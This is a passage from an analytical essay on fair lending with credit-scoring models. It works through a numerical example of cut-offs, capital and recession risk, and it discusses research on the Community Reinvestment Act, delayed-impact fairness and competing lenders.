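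But a shareholder could point to an alternative principle that gives applicants the same loans and spreads the cost across all lenders or taxpayers. That makes the principle that one bank should pay easier to reject. If no such arrangement exists, the shareholder's case is weaker, but they could still object that a principle letting every good cause take 0.3 units from the same people could end up costing them a great deal. The result depends on which alternatives are available, and people applying Scanlon's test have to judge that for themselves.

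Under stakeholder theory, which R. Edward Freeman popularised in *Strategic Management* (1984), managers should consider everyone who affects the firm or is affected by it. That clearly includes refused applicants, as well as shareholders, depositors and the neighbours of a repossessed house. But the theory provides no way to determine which of their interests are claims or how strong those claims are, so a manager could consult all of them and still be unable to answer Friedman's question about shares.

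In practice the two views often lead to the same decision. The Boise State University textbook chapter *Who is Milton Friedman, and why are his views on social responsibility* suggests that the differences between them may be exaggerated. Friedman accepts spending on a local community when it serves the company's long-run interest, and a stakeholder theorist has to keep the company solvent. If a low-band borrower is likely to become a profitable customer in ten years, both could support the loan. They still disagree about loans that will never pay for themselves.

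### Is fairness only a matter of whose side one is on?

Even if a fairness claim has to specify a party, the parties can still argue with each other about what is fair. *Formalising trade-offs beyond algorithmic fairness* defines fairness as a judgement about whether a decision is morally right, and calls it "inherently subjective". But some judgements can be better than others even when people disagree, as with doctors' diagnoses.

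The argument treats a judgment that depends on a comparison as if it depended on who is making it. Whether the station is close depends on where a person is standing, but someone who says that it is close to the town hall can be wrong. Similarly, fairness in Broome's theory depends on how one person's treatment compares with another's. Piller likens it to two people being equally rich, which nobody can tell by looking at only one of them. Once the claims and their strengths are fixed, whether the treatment was fair doesn't depend on who is asking.

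An impartial standard can therefore rule out some lending decisions. Suppose the lender approved the 100 low-band applicants in group A and refused the 500 in group B. This rule gives people with the same chance of repaying different prospects. The principle that Loi and colleagues defend forbids that unless some other relevant feature favours group A, and it is difficult to think of one, even if the 100 approved applicants might call the rule fair to them. The rule also costs the lender 50 units. The same standard would forbid a director who opposed low-band loans because they lose money from making an exception for a shareholder's nephew.

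Impartiality also excludes arguments that treat an interest as a claim. "We would earn more" is a reason for the lender to prefer a rule, and "I need the money" is a reason for an applicant to want a loan, but neither alone shows that someone else has a duty to provide the money. Impartiality also excludes rules that leave some people worse off and benefit no one, such as refusing 400 of group A's safest applicants just to close the gap in approval rates. If creditworthy applicants have claims, Broome's theory counts against that rule both because the lender would turn these 400 people away while approving others whose claims are no stronger, and because it would leave claims unmet that it could have satisfied at a profit.

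Impartial people could accept different rules. Some could accept the single cut-off because they think only people who are likely to repay have a claim to a loan. Others could accept approving group B's low band with a public guarantee because they think past exclusion gives group B an additional claim on society. They would then have to justify refusing the 100 people in group A's low band, who have the same chance of repaying and may be just as poor. A guarantee that covers both groups would avoid that problem, but some of the money would go to people who had not been excluded.

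## When does lending to deprived applicants endanger the lender?

A lender can become less profitable without becoming less safe. In the worked example, the lender equalises approval rates by lending to 400 low-band applicants in group B, which reduces its surplus from 750 units to 550. It can still pay everyone it owes, including the pensioner with a savings account, though a recession could change that.

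### Twice as many defaults

Suppose a recession doubles the number of defaults in every band. The default rate rises from 5% to 10% in the high band, from 15% to 30% in the middle band and from 30% to 60% in the low band. Each additional default costs the lender 5 units, because it loses 4 units and forgoes the 1 it would have earned.

| | One cut-off for everybody | Equal approval rates |
|---|---|---|
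| Loans | 1,400 | 1,800 |
| Defaults in a normal year | 130 | 250 |
| Surplus in a normal year | 750 | 550 |
| Defaults in the recession | 260 | 500 |
| Result in the recession | Surplus of 100 | Loss of 700 |
| Rise in defaults that would wipe out the surplus | 115% | 44% |

The 400 additional loans lose 200 units in a normal year and 800 in the recession, so a director who looked only at normal years would expect a quarter of the recession loss.

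These figures assume that a recession raises each band's default rate in proportion to its usual risk. If it instead added the same 9.3 percentage points to every band's rate, the lender would still earn 100 units with the single cut-off but would lose about 286 with equal approval rates. With equal approval rates, the lender would be in trouble under either assumption, though much less so under the second.

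Defaults that happen independently threaten a lender less than defaults that happen together. If 400 people each have a separate 30% chance of defaulting, between about 102 and 138 of them will default in 95% of cases. Even at the top of that range, the lender loses only 90 units more than it expected. Recessions are dangerous because they make many people default at once. Lending to more people in the same town doesn't reduce this risk if they all work at the same factory.

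### How much can the lender afford to lose?

Capital is the part of a lender's funds that belongs to its owners, so the lender doesn't have to pay it back. Losses reduce capital first, and depositors are at risk only when it runs out.

This example assumes that a default costs the lender the whole loan, so each loan is for 4 units. It ignores running costs and interest on deposits. Under equal approval rates, the lender makes 1,800 loans worth 7,200 units. If the owners supply 10% of this, or 720 units, depositors supply the other 6,480. In the recession, 1,300 borrowers repay 5 units each, or 6,500 in total, which is enough to pay depositors in full and leave 20 units for the owners.

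If the owners had supplied only 5%, the lender would owe depositors 6,840 units and be 340 short. The pensioner, or whoever insures the pensioner's deposit, would bear part of the loss. Owners who supplied 5% under the single cut-off would start with 280 units and finish with 380.

So the same loans can be safe for a bank with plenty of capital but ruin one with little. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the causes of the 2008 crisis for the US government, found that the five largest investment banks had so little capital that a small fall in the value of their assets could have wiped them out. A lender can prepare for a recession by keeping its profits in good years. Two normal years under equal approval rates would add 1,100 units to its capital, more than enough to cover the recession's losses, unless it had already paid those profits out to shareholders.

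It can also lend to fewer low-band applicants. Each low-band loan loses 2 units in the recession, while the rest of the business earns 100. If the lender can afford to lose K units of capital, the number of low-band loans it can make is

(100 + K) / 2.

If the lender could not afford any loss, it could make 50 low-band loans, which would cost it only 25 units in a normal year. To make all 400, it would have to be able to lose 700 units. A lender with ten times as many ordinary borrowers could make all 400 and still earn 200 units in the recession.

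In *Bias and Fairness*, a poster from the consultancy True North Partners, Kisiala proposes that lenders set aside a "fairness budget". In his example on a sample dataset, it costs about £1.5 million to bring men's and women's approval rates within 80% of each other, separately for good and bad risks. A national bank might easily absorb that amount, but it might put a small credit union out of business. The budget needed also depends on the year, since the 400 low-band loans need 200 units in a normal year and 800 in the recession.

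### Charging more instead of refusing

The lender could also approve low-band applicants and charge them more. The break-even calculation then gives an interest rate instead of a cut-off. If a default costs the lender the whole loan, as in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), that rate is (1 − p) / p, where p is the borrower's chance of repaying. For a borrower with a 70% chance, it is about 43%. On a loan of 4 units, the lender would need about 1.71 units of interest instead of the usual 1 unit (25%).

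At this price, the 400 additional loans break even. The lender approves 90% of both groups and its surplus returns to 750. But the 280 low-band borrowers who repay each pay 0.71 units more than other borrowers, or 200 units in total, to cover the defaults of people with similar scores. Their complaint shifts from being refused a loan to the price of one. Something similar may happen in real markets. Fang and colleagues cite a study of US mortgages by Fuster and co-authors, which found that machine learning could expand credit overall while widening the gap in interest rates between racial groups.

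The higher price does little to protect the lender in a recession. If 60% of low-band borrowers default, it reduces the loss on the 400 loans from 800 units to about 686, and the lender's overall loss from 700 to 586. To break even on these loans in the recession, the lender would have to charge a margin of 6 units on a loan of 4, which hardly anyone could pay.

High prices can also cause defaults. If the larger repayments reduced the low band's chance of repaying from 70% to 65%, the break-even margin would rise from 1.71 to 2.15 units, and charging that higher margin might cause more defaults.

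### Lower cut-offs with better predictions

Equal access looks expensive in the worked example because the next applicants below the cut-off are much riskier than those above it. Real scores have no such jump in risk, so a lender that has chosen the most profitable cut-off makes almost nothing on the last person it approves and would lose very little by approving the first few applicants below it.

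*One Threshold Doesn't Fit All* (Meursault, Moulton and colleagues, 2022) compared default rates in lower-income US neighbourhoods, where the median income was below 80% of the median for the surrounding area, with those elsewhere. It used a sample from a panel that follows 5% of Americans with a credit file, and excluded people who were already at least 90 days behind on a debt. Within the next two years, 14.0% of people in lower-income neighbourhoods defaulted, meaning they fell at least 90 days behind on any account, against 7.8% elsewhere.

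The lender in the study is hypothetical. The researchers assumed that people would treat a new loan as they treated their existing debts. This let them classify everyone as a good or bad risk, including people a real lender might have refused. They also assumed, as in the worked example, that one default cancels the gains from four repaid loans.

Two models predicted repayment. Logistic regression is an older method that adds up weighted facts about a person. XGBoost, a newer machine-learning method, builds many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Neither model used the person's neighbourhood.

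Among applicants who would repay, the lender using XGBoost and the most profitable single cut-off approved 91% of those from better-off neighbourhoods and 85% of those from lower-income ones. To close this gap, Meursault and colleagues lowered the cut-off for lower-income neighbourhoods until both figures were about 91%. They didn't change the cut-off for better-off neighbourhoods, so nobody there lost a loan. The Philadelphia Fed's *In Consumer Credit Markets, Can Fairness and Profits Rise Simultaneously?* gives the example of a lender that lowers its minimum score from 700 to 650 for applicants from lower-income areas.

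The researchers then tested both models and the new cut-offs on later records from 2004 to 2019. In lower-income neighbourhoods, the share of people who got a loan and repaid it rose from 58.6% to 68.2%, while the share who got one and defaulted rose from 2.3% to 4.1%. That is 96 more successful borrowers and 18 more defaulters per 1,000 people, so about 16% of the additional loans failed, compared with 30% in the worked example.

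Closing the gap reduced the lender's simulated profit by about 0.6%. But more than five of the additional loans succeeded for each one that failed, so if four successes make up for one failure, these loans should have increased the profit. Both results come from the same pooled test data, so the working paper's numbers aren't quite consistent, and it would be unwise to rely on the exact 0.6% figure.

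The better model more than made up for this cost. If XGBoost with a single cut-off earns 1,000, logistic regression with a single cut-off earns just under 990, and XGBoost with a lower cut-off for lower-income neighbourhoods earns just under 995. A lender that switched from logistic regression to XGBoost and lowered the cut-off for these neighbourhoods would therefore close a seven-point gap in access and still earn about half a percent more than before. In the version published in the *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management*, Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2025) again conclude that the gains from machine learning outweigh the cost to lenders.

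But a lender could adopt the better model, keep the single cut-off and earn the full 1,000. Using the lower cut-off gives up more than half of what the better model adds. The study therefore shows that some lenders could offer fairer access without earning less than they do now, not that fairness costs nothing. A lender that already uses a model like XGBoost has no such gain to offset the cost.

All four researchers worked at the Philadelphia Fed, which also published a guide to the study that describes the results for regulators, lenders and two kinds of applicant. The table follows the Philadelphia Fed's *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning*.

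| Party | What the party wants in the guide | Lower cut-off alone | Lower cut-off and better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Equal access for people who would repay | Gap closes | Gap closes |
| Lender | Profit | Falls | Rises |
| Applicants in lower-income areas | More loans for those who would repay, fewer for those who would default | More of both | More loans for those who would repay, but defaults remain a cost |
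| Applicants elsewhere | To be no worse off | No change | No worse off |

This is a simplification, as the guide notes, since regulators also want banks to stay profitable. The simplification matters to the director who worries about losses. A bank supervisor would ask what happens to the lender in its worst year, which the table doesn't cover.

The study doesn't cover it either. Its profit measure counts only whether loans were repaid or defaulted, not their size or interest rate, and it combines 16 years of results without testing a recession separately. Both models also predicted less accurately around the 2008 crisis. The model tested on 2008 and 2009 had learned from records that started in 2004 and 2005, when house prices were still rising. A lender that relied on better predictions to offset the losses from a lower cut-off could see those predictions get worse just as defaults increased.

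Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) provide further evidence that better models can help deprived applicants. In *Credit Scores*, they compared a widely used US score with a machine-learning model and found that the model was more accurate for young, low-income and minority borrowers and improved their standing. But Blattner and Nelson found that even separate models for each group hardly reduced the difference in accuracy between groups. The two findings are compatible because a better model can improve predictions for everyone and still be less accurate for some groups than for others.

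### Earlier estimates of the cost

Fairness appeared much more expensive in an earlier comparison. Kozodoi and colleagues tested eight methods for making credit models fairer to applicants under 25, using seven sets of loan records, the largest with more than 300,000 applicants. Some methods change the data before training, some add a penalty for unfairness during training, and others adjust the results afterwards.

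The eight methods reduced profit by 22% on average, compared with a model that ignored fairness. But this average is a poor measure of what fairness costs, because three of the methods reduced profit and also widened the gap in error rates. The cheapest method reduced profit by 4% and narrowed the gap by only 9%. The method that narrowed the gap most, by 75%, reduced profit by 31%.

Kozodoi and colleagues could bring the gap in error rates below 0.2 at a cost of about 5% of profit by choosing the best combination of method and model for each dataset. Removing the gap completely cost more than 35%. The last reductions were more expensive than the first, as one would expect when a lender moves further below its most profitable cut-off. A gap of 0.2 is still large, though. The gap in the worked example is 0.40 by the same measure, which averages the gap among people who would repay and the gap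 among people who would default.

Their measure of profit also differs from a lender's accounts because it subtracts the profit that the lender misses by refusing someone who would have repaid. In the worked example, this measure would give 330 units for the single cut-off and 410 for equal approval rates, even though equal approval rates leave the lender with 200 units less. They also assumed that an average default costs about as much as a repaid loan earns, while Meursault and colleagues assumed that it costs four times as much. It's therefore hard to tell how much of the difference between 5% or 35% and 0.6% comes from better methods.

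Later work hasn't settled how much fairness rules cost a lender. In *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending*, Bansal (2025) found in simulations that equal opportunity usually costs a lender less than equal approval rates. In the worked example, equal opportunity costs slightly more. It requires about 411 low-band loans to group B and costs about 206 units, compared with 400 loans and 200 units for equal approval rates. Bansal also found that removing protected characteristics from the model did better than explicit fairness methods on both fairness and profit. That result came from synthetic data, and a lender whose other data reveal an applicant's group shouldn't expect the same.

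### Did a lending law cause the 2008 crisis?

The largest real-world test of the argument about stability concerns the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 US law that encourages banks to lend where they take deposits, including in poorer neighbourhoods. After the 2008 financial crisis, critics blamed the Act for pushing banks into risky mortgages.

*Did the Community Reinvestment Act (CRA) Lead to Risky Lending?* (Agarwal, Benmelech and colleagues, 2012) answers "Yes, it did." Regulators examine banks under the Act every few years and consider the results when a bank wants to merge or open branches. The researchers expected banks to try hardest to satisfy the Act around an examination, so they compared banks close to an examination with other banks lending in the same neighbourhood in the same month. This comparison rules out explanations such as a local housing boom. Their data included more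 than 94 million mortgage applications from 1999 to 2009.

In the six quarters around an examination, banks increased their lending by about 5%, and the loans were about 15% more likely to go bad. Few of these loans went bad in their first year, however. In the neighbourhoods that the Act targets, loans made just after an examination began were 0.4 percentage points more likely to fall 90 days behind within a year, against an average of 1.2%.

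The effects were strongest at banks with more than $50 billion in assets and between 2004 and 2006, when lenders could easily sell risky mortgages to investors. A bank that sells a loan may pass the danger on to someone else, so the institution that later failed could be a different firm from the one that made the risky loan. Borrowers' credit scores were only about seven points lower around examinations, but the share of loans with little proof of income rose by 23%. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that banks took risks regulators would find hard to see.

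This design measures only what banks do differently around examinations. The researchers consider their estimate of the Act's effect a minimum, because banks may also lend more between examinations to comply with it. The estimate doesn't show that the additional loans were numerous enough to cause a financial crisis. The researchers also accept that the Act might be worth its costs if it gives credit to people lenders would otherwise have excluded.

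Bhutta and Ringo, two Federal Reserve economists, dispute this interpretation in *Assessing the Community Reinvestment Act's Role in the Financial Crisis* (2015). They point out that examiners look at loans made well before the examination, so a last-minute rush to lend would do a bank little good. In Agarwal and colleagues' own results, approvals also rose by 3.5 percentage points for the highest-income third of applicants in neighbourhoods that the Act doesn't target. Most of those loans would have done little for a bank's rating, so something else may have been different about these banks at the time.

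The best evidence that the Act didn't cause the crisis is the small share of subprime lending it covered. Bhutta and Canner (2009), in *Did the CRA cause the mortgage market meltdown?*, looked at higher-priced mortgages from 2005 and 2006, a rough measure of subprime lending. Only 6% were loans that banks had made to lower-income borrowers or neighbourhoods in the areas where the Act applied to those banks. The Act could therefore have directly caused at most 6% of higher-priced mortgages, although this figure doesn't rule out indirect effects, such as other lenders relaxing their standards to compete.

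Loans connected with the Act also performed fairly well. Bhutta and Ringo report that those made in 2006 went bad less than half as often as loans in lower-income neighbourhoods generally, and less often than mortgages from that year overall. This comparison doesn't show the Act's effect, because banks and other lenders may have had different customers.

A closer comparison is between neighbourhoods just below and just above the income limit that decides which ones the Act targets. These should be similar in most other ways, and two studies found almost the same default rates in both groups. Agarwal and colleagues reasonably object that banks also get credit for lending to low-income people in neighbourhoods above the limit, so the Act could have increased risk in both groups without creating a difference between them.

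Critics also point to banks' public pledges to lend about $4 trillion under the Act between 1997 and 2005. JPMorgan Chase made the largest pledge, $800 billion, but the inquiry commission found that less than a quarter of it was for the borrowers and neighbourhoods that the Act targets. A Citigroup manager told the commission that banks would have made most of the pledged loans anyway.

The commission's majority did not consider the Act a significant cause. It blamed failures of regulation and management, heavy borrowing and thin capital. Peter Wallison, a dissenting commissioner, objected in a statement to the House Financial Services Committee that the majority hadn't investigated housing policy thoroughly enough to support its claims. His dissent in the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission report quotes a 2005 study for the US housing department, which found that the Act and several other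 policies had strongly encouraged lending to low-income and minority borrowers, some of them higher-risk. That finding doesn't separate the Act's effect from that of the other policies or measure how many defaults any of them caused.

In *Reexamining the 'Role of the Community Reinvestment Act in Mortgage Supply'*, Brevoort (2024) found a dating error in a later study by Vahid Saadi that had seemed to strengthen the critics' case. Saadi wrote in a summary for the Cato Institute that the Act had intensified the housing boom and bust and led to more foreclosures in eligible areas. But the study dated a change in the Act's rules to mid-1998, two and a half years too late. With the right date, a similar analysis showed no link with riskier lending. Brevoort attributes the original result to the collapse of an earlier subprime market after Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998. The error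 doesn't affect Agarwal and colleagues' study, which relies on the timing of examinations.

Much of the evidence defending the Act comes from economists at the Federal Reserve, which helps enforce it. A sceptic could fairly point this out, but Agarwal also worked at a Federal Reserve bank when he and his colleagues did their analysis.

Economists still disagree about whether the Act increased lending much. Ringo (2017), in *Mortgage Lending, Default and the Community Reinvestment Act*, found a substantial increase, especially for low-income borrowers. Conway, Glaser and Plosser (2023) used three methods and found no significant effect on how much people borrowed. They attribute this partly to mortgages moving to banks from lenders the Act doesn't cover. If so, the Act could increase the risk banks carry without giving deprived applicants more credit.

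Lenders can serve lower-income borrowers without accepting the low band's 30% default rate. Bhutta and Ringo describe banks that worked with non-profit organisations to screen applicants more carefully and give them financial advice. They also cite a study of a major lending programme connected with the Act, which found that the programme's loans from 2003 to 2006 performed almost as well as ordinary prime mortgages during the housing bust. If such measures cut the low band's default rate from 30% to 20%, the 400 additional loans in the worked example would break even in a normal year. In a recession that doubled defaults, they would lose 400 units instead of 800, and the lender would still need enough capital to cover an overall loss of 300.

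## When does a loan help the deprived applicant?

When the lender equalises approval rates by lending to 400 low-band applicants, 280 repay and 120 default. The loans plausibly help the 280, but the 120 end up with a debt they couldn't pay, and perhaps a worse credit record than a refusal would have left them. The director who favours these loans has so far assumed that they help the people who get them.

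Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, weigh these outcomes using a simple model in which repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score, defaulting lowers it, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. They then calculate whether a lending rule raises or lowers a group's average score.

### Two break-even points

In their simulations, on a scale from 300 to 850, a borrower gains 75 points by repaying and loses 150 by defaulting. Someone who repays with probability p can therefore expect a change of

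75 × p − 150 × (1 − p)

points, which is zero when p = 150 / (75 + 150), or two thirds. The lender's break-even point is higher, at 80%, because a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns but costs the borrower only twice what repayment brings.

| Chance of repaying | Lender's average gain | Borrower's average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (high band) | 0.75 units | 63.75 points |
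| 85% (middle band) | 0.25 units | 41.25 points |
| 70% (low band) | −0.5 units | 7.5 points |
| 60% (nobody in the example) | −1 unit | −15 points |

When the chance of repayment is above 80%, the borrower and the lender both gain on average. Between two thirds and 80%, the borrower gains and the lender loses, and below two thirds both lose. The low band is in the middle range, so on these numbers the two directors' disagreement reflects a real conflict of interest. If the low band had a 60% chance of repaying, both directors would have a reason to refuse those applicants.

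The low band is only just in the middle zone, though. The 280 borrowers who repay gain a total of 21,000 points, while the 120 who default lose 18,000. A default penalty of 175 points would cancel the net gain. In the recession that doubles defaults, the average low-band borrower would lose 60 points. The average borrower would also lose 3.75 points if charging the low band more reduced its chance of repaying to 65%, even if the lender had set the price to break even.

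Liu and colleagues chose the 75 and 150 points for their simulations rather than estimating them from borrowers' records. A score is also an incomplete measure of how someone's life is going. A car loan may help a borrower keep a job for a year even if they default, and repaying it may mean skipping meals.

### When equal approval rates go too far

A lender that approves the safest applicants first raises a group's average score quickly to begin with. The gains shrink as it reaches riskier people, and each loan to someone with less than a two-thirds chance of repaying lowers the average. If the lender continues long enough, the group's average score ends up lower than if nobody in it had received a loan, which Liu and colleagues call active harm. They prove that a lender interested only in profit never causes active harm, provided that its break-even chance of repayment is above the borrower's,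 which is two-thirds here. Such a lender usually stops while more loans would still raise the average.

Requiring equal approval rates can push a lender past that point, especially when the disadvantaged group is small. In the worked example, the most profitable shared approval rate is 60%, which earns the lender 625 units. At that rate, it refuses group A's middle band and makes only 100 low-band loans in group B. But if group A had more than twice as many applicants as group B, refusing A's middle band would cost the lender more than lending to B's low band. The most profitable shared rate would then be 90%, and the lender would lower its standard for group B to reach it.

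Liu and colleagues tested this with 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, treating 82% of the population as white and 18% as Black. When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, equal approval rates lowered Black applicants' average score. Equal opportunity and profit maximisation had about the same effect on that score, and neither lowered it. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, equal approval rates didn't lower it either, presumably because the lender approves fewer white applicants and so needs to approve fewer Black applicants to equalise the rates.

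The scores and repayment rates were real, but the loans were hypothetical, and the repayment rates came from debts people already had. The result also depends on how many people are in each zone. In the worked example, with the same four-to-one ratio, approving 90% of both groups raises group B's average gain from 25.1 points to 28.1, because everyone in the example has at least a two-thirds chance of repaying.

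Equal opportunity isn't always the safer test. Liu and colleagues prove that it can also cause active harm in some populations, and that in others it makes the lender approve fewer disadvantaged applicants than a lender seeking only profit would.

They suggest a more direct approach, in which the lender decides how much profit it can give up and spends it on raising the disadvantaged group's average score as much as possible. With 250 units to spend, the lender in the worked example would approve all 500 of group B's low-band applicants. It would not go below a two-thirds chance of repayment, even if it had money left, and group A's approval rate would no longer matter. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) describes a related algorithm that looks for the most accurate model whose later effects on people stay within chosen limits. Both approaches need a good estimate of how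 a loan affects the borrower, and lenders don't usually collect that information.

### A fairer rule that helps the lender later

Loans that lose money today could bring the lender better customers later. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo study when this happens, using a similar model of score changes. They compare lending rules that give fairness different weights, from 0 (only the lender's losses count) to 1 (only fairness counts). Among today's applicants, putting more weight on fairness never reduces the lender's losses. The loans then change people's scores, and the same people apply again under the same rule.

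The result depends on what "fairer" means. A rule is fairer in the Rawlsian sense if it reduces the burden on the worse-off group, measured for example by the share of its applicants whom the lender refuses. Giving more weight to reducing this burden never lowers any group's approval rate. A rule is fairer in the egalitarian sense if it narrows the gap between the groups, which a lender can also do by refusing more people in the better-off group.

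The main condition for the Rawlsian version is that approving disadvantaged applicants at the lender's break-even point leads to smaller later losses than refusing them. When this holds, for any rule that gives fairness no weight or very little, there is a fairer rule that is at least as good for both the lender and the worse-off group after the scores have changed, and better for at least one of them.

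An applicant at the break-even point costs the lender nothing on average on the current loan. If they repay, their score rises and the next loan should be profitable. If they default, the lender can refuse them next time. So if the lender counts only what it earns and loses on its loans, the condition holds whenever repaying one loan makes a person more likely to repay the next.

The egalitarian version needs two further conditions. The lender must later gain more from disadvantaged applicants than it loses by refusing profitable applicants in the other group. The disadvantaged group must also not overtake the other group, since that would create a gap in the opposite direction.

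Valdrighi and colleagues simulated 500,000 applicants, 12% of them Black, based on the same 2003 credit data. A default cost the lender five times what a repaid loan earned, so the lender broke even when 83% of loans were repaid. The most profitable cut-off score was about 655 for Black applicants and 600 for white applicants, because the two groups repaid at different rates at the same score. The table gives the results for the Rawlsian version.

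| Points gained by repaying | Weight on fairness below which a fairer rule is better | Cut-off for Black applicants at that weight |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | about 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | about 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | about 550 |

The cut-off for White applicants didn't change in any of the three cases. The more a borrower gains by repaying, the more reason the lender itself has to lower the cut-off for Black applicants.

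The egalitarian version had the opposite result for the lender, whose later losses were lowest when it ignored fairness. When the weight on fairness was close to 0.4, this version raised the cut-off for white applicants to 700. Most applicants were white, so the profit the lender lost on them outweighed its gain on Black applicants.

These comparisons count only the second round of loans and leave out the lender's first-round losses. Those losses are tiny for applicants just below the break-even point, but they matter for the low band in the worked example. Suppose all 280 low-band borrowers who repay move up to the middle band, and the lender then goes back to its single cut-off. Their second loans earn 70 units, so the second round looks better than if the lender had refused them at the start, but over both rounds the lender is still 130 units worse off. It would need almost three such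 rounds to recover the 200 units it lost in the first, and some of the 280 would default along the way.

These simulations also assume that a refused applicant loses 50 points, which makes approval look better for applicants. Liu and colleagues assume that refusal causes no change, and describe its real effect as small compared with that of a default. With the 50-point penalty, an applicant who gains 75 points by repaying would be better off with a loan if their chance of repaying is above 44%. The penalty doesn't affect the lender's own condition.

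### When the lender gains because applicants decline

Valdrighi and colleagues warn that if a lender counts wrongful refusals as losses, as Kozodoi and colleagues did, it can appear to do better because its applicants have become less creditworthy.

Suppose the lender refuses 100 people who each have a 70% chance of repaying. It makes 70 mistakes, and each counts as one unit of missed profit. Now suppose the same people had earlier received loans, defaulted and fallen to a 40% chance. Refusing them is now a mistake in only 40 cases, so the measured loss is 30 units lower, even though the lender has no more money and the applicants are worse off.

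To test this, the researchers simulated an extreme case in which repaying never raised a score and defaulting lowered it by 150 points. As the weight on fairness rose, the lender approved more Black applicants, and their average chance of repaying fell. The lender's result on the loans it made never improved. Its loss from mistakes shrank at first, so someone who looked only at that figure and the approval rates could have concluded that both the lender and the applicants were better off.

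A fairness measure can have the same defect. If a refusal damaged people's creditworthiness more than a default did, a lender could reduce its wrongful refusals by refusing people and waiting until fewer of them could repay.

### Several fair lenders in an unfair market

These models contain one lender, but applicants can try another bank if one refuses them. *Fairness under Competition* (Gradwohl, Shapira and Tennenholtz, 2025) shows that each lender can pass the equal opportunity test while the market as a whole fails it.

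Suppose two lenders each wrongly refuse 20% of the applicants who would repay, in both the better-off and the deprived group. For better-off applicants, each lender uses its own data and model, and the two models' errors are independent, so both lenders refuse only 4% (20% of 20%) of those who would repay. Neither lender has enough data on deprived applicants, so both buy the same score from another company and refuse the same people. Among applicants who would repay, 96% of the better-off therefore get at least one offer, compared with 80% of the deprived.

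The same gap appears if the lenders use separate models but each deprived applicant can reach only one lender, for example because the other has no branch nearby.

Making one lender fairer can create a gap in access to loans between groups. For example, a general lender might serve everyone while a specialist serves only group A. The specialist never makes a mistake, and the general lender wrongly refuses some people in group A but nobody in group B. Everyone who would repay can therefore get a loan from at least one of them. If a regulator then requires the general lender to pass the equal opportunity test, it may comply by wrongly refusing people in group B as often as people in group A. The people in group B whom it wrongly refuses cannot get a loan, because the specialist does not serve them.

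Gradwohl and colleagues looked for this effect in about 890,000 loans from Lending Club, an online lending platform. The data didn't include race or sex, so they compared borrowers who had a mortgage with those who didn't. When two simulated lenders competed for the same borrowers using models trained on only 300 loans, correcting each lender's model made the market less fair in nearly four out of five runs. With 100,000 loans, this happened in 16% to 30% of runs, depending on how the two models differed. When one lender served only people with mortgages, it didn't happen in any run with 100,000 loans.

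These figures measure how often the gap grew, and it may not have grown by much. In the one run described in detail, it rose from 0.02 to 0.44 percentage points. A regulator could reasonably ignore a gap of that size, but not the 16-point gap in the example with a shared score.

### Less reason to invest in accuracy

Better predictions are the most promising way to reduce the conflict between lenders and applicants, but they cost money. Fu, Aseri and colleagues (2022) argue in *“Un”Fair Machine Learning Algorithms* that a fairness requirement can make a lender less willing to pay for them.

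In one model, a lender can spend money on data and better algorithms to separate applicants who will repay from those who won't, but the same spending produces less accurate predictions for the disadvantaged group. With a single cut-off for everybody, the lender keeps the full benefit of better predictions. Under equal opportunity, it has to set a lower cut-off for the disadvantaged group, and the additional loans lose money on average. Better predictions then earn the lender less, so it spends less on them.

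This affects disadvantaged applicants in two ways. The lower cut-off means more of them are approved, but a lender with poorer predictions becomes more cautious and raises its cut-offs for everyone. When lending to the disadvantaged group is risky enough, the second effect is larger. Then, compared with the single cut-off, fewer disadvantaged applicants who would repay get loans, and a larger share of those who borrow default. The lender and the other applicants are worse off too. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) describes a related problem in medicine, where requiring equally accurate predictions for two groups of patients can harm the disadvantaged one.

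The worked example is far from this situation. Approving everyone in group B would earn the lender 795 units and lose it 820. Because these amounts are nearly equal, additional loans to the group cost the lender little overall, and it has almost no reason to spend less on accuracy. The model also assumes that approving everyone would lose money in both groups, but in the example, approving everyone in group A would earn 475 units.

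Fu and colleagues give data for only one step of the argument, the difference in accuracy. On 3,776 loan applications from the lending platform Prosper, their best model predicted repayment correctly for 73% of men and 65% of women. They don't show that any lender has cut its spending because of a fairness rule. But their argument weakens the hopeful result from Meursault and colleagues, in which a better model offset the cost of a lower cut-off, because that calculation assumed the lender would have the better model.

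### What happened to real borrowers

All the results so far come from models and simulations, even those that used real credit scores. To find out how a loan affects borrowers, researchers need to compare them with similar people who didn't get one.

A consumer lender in South Africa tested this directly by encouraging its loan officers to approve randomly chosen applicants whom it would otherwise have narrowly rejected. Interest rates in that market were around 200% a year, and about 20% of new borrowers defaulted. The additional loans still significantly improved many measures of the applicants' finances and well-being, and there was some evidence that the lender made money on them. If it did, both sides gained, and the lender's cut-off had been too strict.

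Fracassi, Garmaise and colleagues studied small business loans to Americans with poor credit by comparing applicants on either side of the cutoff where an automated system changed its recommendation. New businesses that got a loan were much more likely to survive, earned more and created more jobs. This supports the director's claim that credit helps families acquire businesses, though the applicants in this study already had one.

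In a randomised study, *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?* found that loans designed only to improve borrowers' credit scores had no average effect on those scores. People who already had other loans did worse, and people who had none did better. A lender that used one average figure for everyone, as the model with 75 and 150 points does, would miss this difference.

The model treats a higher credit score as the benefit, but a higher score can also lead some borrowers into larger debts. In *Winners and Losers of Marketplace Lending*, Chava and Paradkar followed people who borrowed through an online platform, many of whom used the money to pay off credit cards. Their card balances halved and their scores rose. Banks then offered them more credit, their total debt grew, and card defaults rose sharply, especially among borrowers with poor credit.

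The effect of default is harder to measure, because people who default are often in difficulty already. Among payday borrowers, who take small, expensive loans for a few weeks, the credit scores of those who defaulted changed about as much as the scores of those who didn't. Defaulters' scores also rose unusually fast for at least two years afterwards. A lasting penalty of 150 points would therefore be far too high for this kind of loan. Default can still do harm that a credit score doesn't record, such as calls from debt collectors or a repossessed car, and a family that defaults on a mortgage can lose its home.

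### Expensive credit for people whom banks refuse

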